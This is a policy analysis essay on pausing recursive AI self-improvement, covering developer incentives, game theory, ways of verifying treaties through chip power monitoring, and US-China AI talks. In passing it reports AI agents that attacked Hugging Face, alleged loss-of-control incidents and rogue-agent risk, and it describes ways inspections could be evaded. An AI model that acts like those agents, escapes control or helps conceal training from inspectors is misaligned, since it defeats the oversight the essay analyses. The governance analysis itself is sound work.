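Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. Earlier in the year METR studied the risk of rogue agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains the difference. Evidence about how an AI lab speeds up its research also describes its competitive advantage, so companies may be least willing to be checked on the question that matters most for self-improvement.

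### The cost of stopping

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and its accounts give some idea of what a long halt would cost. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the rate of its third quarter, when it took in almost $17 billion and made an operating loss. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing very quickly, which presumably requires better models.

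The company could afford a six-week delay, but a delay of several years might threaten it. About $70 billion of the commitments fall due within 12 months, which is about $8 billion every six weeks if the payments are spread evenly. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing was expected to bring in another $79 billion.

Other shareholders can't force the founders to end a pause, because the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Commercial pressure is more likely to come from lenders, customers, or employees whose savings are in the shares. Non-founder staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. An engineer deciding whether to raise an alarm may now know that doing so could lower the share price.

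On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its models are safe. He also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Read literally, this goes further than the February policy, because he made no exception for a company without a significant lead. But the founders who would have to keep the promise also own shares that could lose much of their value during a long pause.

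California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a loss of control, including the attack on Hugging Face. A court may reject these allegations.

### Stopping before something goes wrong

All the known pauses followed an incident or a worrying test result. Safety policies are meant to make developers act on test results, so the early pause on Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 deserve more credit than the pauses that came after a break-in. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. No single failure forced Anthropic's training delay, but it also came after a summer of break-ins.

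Outsiders also see mostly the occasions on which a company stopped, and don't know how often staff considered stopping but carried on. Five pauses could mean that companies stopped every time they considered it, or only one time in ten if they considered it fifty times. California's count of 80 incidents suggests that OpenAI's rate is closer to the lower figure, because it has announced only a few pauses, though many of the incidents may have been too small to need one.

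None of the known pauses resulted from a written threshold for automated research. Those that have ended lasted no more than weeks, and the companies involved stayed at or near the front of the field. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will accept a short delay to fix a specific fault, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year because its models had become too good at research, with nothing visibly broken and a rival about to overtake it.

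Anthropic will decide in January whether to extend its training delay. This will be a slightly harder test, because it is now a listed company. If Anthropic published beforehand the results it needed to resume training, and let METR's embedded staff report whether it had achieved them, outsiders could check a decision to resume, which they usually cannot do.

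## Would restraint by some be undone by others?

If Anthropic extends its delay in January, the world will be safer only if its rivals don't start the postponed work in the meantime. A developer's decision should therefore depend on what it expects its rivals to do as well as how dangerous it thinks the work is.

### Two developers, one decision

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) models the choice as a game between two players, who each either start recursive self-improvement or wait. Starting gives that player alone a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of *r*, which both players suffer equally.

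If both players start such a process, the damage might double. It might instead stay the same, if these processes either always end in disaster or never do. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. The table gives one player's payoff.

| | Both start | You start, rival waits | You wait, rival starts | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* | −*r* | 0 |
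| Risks don't add up | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* | −*r* | 0 |

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to start an unsupervised self-improvement process. Starting is worth $100 billion to the developer that does it, each process does $75 billion of expected damage to both developers, and the risks add up. If its rival waits, a developer gains $25 billion by starting and nothing by waiting. If its rival starts, it loses $50 billion by starting too and $75 billion by waiting. Each developer does better by starting in either case, so both start and each loses $50 billion, though both would have preferred that neither start. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a promise to wait is worth little because each developer gains by breaking it.

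The result depends on how much damage the developers expect. If they expect only $25 billion, both still start, but each gains $50 billion. If they expect $150 billion, each would lose by starting whatever its rival does, so both wait without any agreement. In general, both gain by starting when the expected damage is below $50 billion, and both wait when it is above $100 billion. Between those figures, each starts even though both would do better to wait. So when risks add up, developers most need an enforceable agreement if they think the danger is moderate.

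If the two developers' risks don't add together, damage of $150 billion no longer makes waiting the safe choice. A developer that starts loses $50 billion whether or not its rival starts. If it waits, it loses nothing when its rival also waits and $150 billion when its rival starts. Each therefore wants to do what the other does. Conitzer compares them to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. But if one tenant lights them, the other's choice won't affect whether the house burns down, so the other may as well enjoy candles too.

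In this version the choice depends on how likely the rival is to start. If the probability is *p*, waiting costs an average of $150 billion × *p*, while starting costs $50 billion, so a developer should start if *p* is above one third. A little distrust is enough to pass that threshold. With four rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that at least one starts is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The threshold rises with the damage. At $1 trillion of damage, a developer should wait unless it is more than 90% sure that somebody else will start.

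A change in payoffs can also reverse the choice. Conitzer's model has no extra penalty for being left behind, the outcome Amodei fears if an authoritarian state gets there first. Suppose a player that waits while its rival starts loses another $60 billion. In the version where risks add up, with damage of $150 billion, it would now lose $210 billion by waiting and $200 billion by starting. It would therefore start if its rival did, whereas without the penalty it would wait. If its rival waited, it would still wait too.

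### What one developer's restraint achieves

Conitzer gives both players the same estimate of the danger, but real developers disagree. A developer that expects the damage to be smaller than its own benefit will start whatever the others do. If the risks add up, a more worried rival can still wait and prevent half of the damage. Otherwise, waiting prevents nothing, so one optimistic developer is enough to make everyone start.

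The combined risk from several self-improvement processes depends largely on whether they would fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. If the chances are independent, two processes together carry a 19% chance of disaster. If a shared fault would ruin both or neither, the chance stays at 10%. The leading developers use similar methods, so a shared fault is fairly plausible, and a company that stops alone may reduce the danger less than it hopes.

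Nobody knows the value of *r*. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks some people were imagining a much stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that runs factories and robots, and others an AI whose thinking people couldn't follow at all. The damage could differ enormously between these, so the game can show how beliefs lead to choices but not which beliefs are right.

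The model also assumes a single moment of decision, whereas people may give up control of AI research one step at a time. Conitzer uses this gradual change to explain how sensible players could end up in the worse outcome. Developers are used to everyone pushing ahead with weaker systems, so they expect everyone to push ahead with stronger ones too. He suggests that a clearly defined red line could give developers a definite point at which to decide. That would help only if others could see a developer cross it.

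### How long a lead lasts

In the game, either player can start today. If the rival is years behind, the leader can wait without worrying, so the size of the lead matters a great deal.

Most available estimates of the lead are in months. Amodei says the leading American companies are a few months apart and, in most cases, no more than six months to a year ahead of Chinese models. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Amodei and Bessent both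 support limiting China's access to chips, so neither is a neutral judge of the lead.

Chinese models can be only months behind American ones even though Chinese chips are years behind, because Chinese developers can still buy or rent some foreign chips and learn from what American companies publish. But the gap in chips may matter more once AI does the research, since the number of agents a developer can run depends on its computing power. In that case, a country with fewer chips would fall further behind, and the leader could wait longer without losing its lead than today's gap in models suggests.

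A lead of six to 12 months would at best cover the first of the one or two extra years that Amodei wants for safety research. The lead could also run out early. If AI doubles the follower's pace, the follower makes six months of progress in three. But a follower that relies on copying will slow down when there is nothing new to copy. A single American company could slow down for less time, because a domestic rival would overtake it first.

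Smaller groups could also undermine restraint by the leading developers. Conitzer lists several start-ups that are pursuing recursive self-improvement, including one, Recursive, that works on nothing else. Developers can't withdraw a model once they have published its weights, so a pause by the leaders wouldn't stop others from experimenting with published models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a system called A-Evolve-Training that improved a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks with no person in the loop. The system proposed changes, launched training runs and selected which changes to keep, and its model came eighth of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard. When its internal measure of progress stopped matching outside results, the system detected the mismatch and changed its search.

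People had set the goal and the range of things the system could try, and the model was far below the frontier. Such projects still lag behind the leaders because they have less computing power. When Conitzer asked an AI to train a language model from scratch with an ordinary user's resources, it did every step by itself, but the model was poor. Followers could therefore undo the leaders' restraint, though probably not immediately. The leaders would gain time, and more if the followers also had trouble getting chips.

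### What inspectors would have to show

Better information can change a developer's choice without changing anyone's view of the danger. In the flammable house example, if the damage were $150 billion, inspectors would only have to convince each developer that the chance its rival had started was below one in three.

Preventing cheating in the Prisoner's Dilemma also requires a penalty. At damage of $75 billion, a developer gains $25 billion by cheating. If inspectors have an even chance of catching it, a penalty of more than $50 billion makes cheating unprofitable on average. Inspection needn't be perfect, provided that someone is willing and able to impose the penalty.

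Testing the products that companies sell would not be enough to verify restraint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that such tests wouldn't reveal large private uses of AI, including unsafe research, and self-improvement is private by nature. The paper sets out more than 20 other mechanisms in six layers, and the research still needed to make them work. To verify a pause on self-improvement, inspectors would have to find large computations, tell training from ordinary use, and show that any work they allowed wasn't improving a successor.

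| Task | Usable now | Tested in a laboratory or on a computer model | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find large computations | Satellite images, power records, visits to known sites | Recognising training from a data centre's power draw | An international register of AI chips |
| Tell training from ordinary use | Inspection of software and records, if the operator cooperates | Recognising training from the current that a chip draws | Slower links between chips |
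| Show that permitted work isn't improving a successor | No established method | No established method | Outside evaluators who can read a company's logs |

A large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether a power meter could also show what kind of work the site mainly does. The paper uses a mathematical model of power demand, so the method still needs testing on real data centres. A state might also hide a large training run by dividing it among many smaller sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns. Better training methods make this problem worse every year.

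Inspectors can learn more from individual chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a sensor on the power supply of AI chips and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their software distinguished training from ordinary use and from other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. Training was easiest to recognise when the program was updating the model's weights.

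This is a strong result for operators who aren't hiding anything, but a real inspection would involve far more readings. If the software mistook 3% of non-training readings for training, one reading from each of 10,000 chips doing other work would produce about 300 false alarms. Repeating the readings would reduce that number, unless the same unusual program caused the same mistake each time.

Inspectors could also record what permitted work looks like and investigate anything that doesn't match. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) calls this a signature check. Inspectors would need temporary access to the operator's machines to make the recordings. They wouldn't need to know what every kind of training looks like, which is useful when methods change quickly. But the operator would have to declare its work in detail and update the declaration whenever it changed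 its software.

States could instead make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast chips exchange data. Training a big model requires many chips to share results constantly, while answering customers' questions requires much less sharing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers the idea promising and probably feasible with existing technology, though it has many drawbacks, including that it depends on how companies train models today.

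Self-improvement weakens the distinction between training and ordinary use, which all these methods rely on. When an agent designs an experiment or writes training code, the chip runs the same kind of computation as in ordinary use. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction, because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which looks much like serving customers. Inspectors who correctly identified every training run could still miss the agents planning the next one.

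Suppose a treaty lets a company keep serving customers and doing safety research. The company uses its model to write 100,000 programming problems and says they are for testing safeguards. The problems would also make good training data for a stronger model, and the sensors can't show how the company will use them. An inspector would have to trace the files through the company's records, and would need some assurance that the records were complete.

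Chen and colleagues found no method for showing that a training process isn't improving itself past a set limit. They call this the most neglected area in the literature they surveyed. Only 60 of the 1,250 papers dealt with theory, limits and safety together. They sampled papers up to early July 2026 and searched for work on self-improvement, not arms control. The experiments with chips' power supplies came later, but they test whether a chip is training a model, not whether an AI system directed the training or will use the result.

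For now, the most plausible way to answer that question is to place outsiders inside the company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do with METR and others. This would be much harder between rival states. A Chinese inspector who could tell whether an American model was improving its successor would also learn how American companies build models, and China would object to an American inspector for the same reason.

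### Silos and training runs

Chen and colleagues note that Anthropic has suggested arms control as a model for coordinating a slowdown. When the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers in 1972, each could count the other's silos from space. Silos stay in place, take a long time to build and have only one purpose.

A large data centre is at least as visible as a silo, but a satellite can't show what it is computing. The same chips can serve customers one week and train a model the next, and the trained model is a file that its owner can copy and move. A state could therefore hide a training run by concealing only how it uses the building, whereas it would have to hide a silo itself.

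A single violation could also matter more with AI than with missiles. Inspectors could miss a few extra missiles among a thousand without much harm, but one hidden run might be enough to start a process of self-improvement. That run might also be short, which would make it harder to catch. If inspectors had a 30% chance of detecting a violation in any given month, they would have an 88% chance of catching one that lasted six months, but only a 30% chance of catching one that lasted a single month. Inspections therefore have to get better as AI research gets faster.

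Chips are AI's closest equivalent to missile silos. They are physical objects, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them, so states could count them and track where they go, as the MIRI draft treaty proposes.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI, but apparently not inspections. They met on the subject in Geneva in 2024. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, and that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, despite the Geneva meeting. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

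President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council described the same arrangements but called the talks an "AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the American term, said it "respects the US side's wording".

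The two leaders differed more in how they described the purpose. Before the talks, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control at all times.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that a dialogue there would involve sharing test methods and setting up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

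The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's official account promised more cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi urged China and the United States to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

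None of these accounts mentions AI systems that improve themselves. The phrase about keeping AI under human control could cover the subject, but it is too general to commit either country to supervising AI research. The military understanding is more specific, but it concerns how armed forces use AI, not how companies build it.

The rivalry between the United States and China continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. McGuire thought the limited results in September might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

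In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended in July that the talks remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without arms-control negotiations or any discussion of chip exports. This is probably a sensible start. Such an exchange could help most if the two countries are like the tenants in the flammable house, each willing to hold back if confident that the other will. If they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each would be tempted to go ahead even if confident that the other would wait, so the talks would have to lead to an agreement that both sides could verify and enforce.

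Amodei proposed a sequence of this kind to the UN Security Council in September. Countries would begin with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts instead.

Even those will take work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, said both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would count accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research as incidents. Under that definition, one country might have to tell the other about a self-improving system that had escaped its developers' control, but not about a company's decision to start one.
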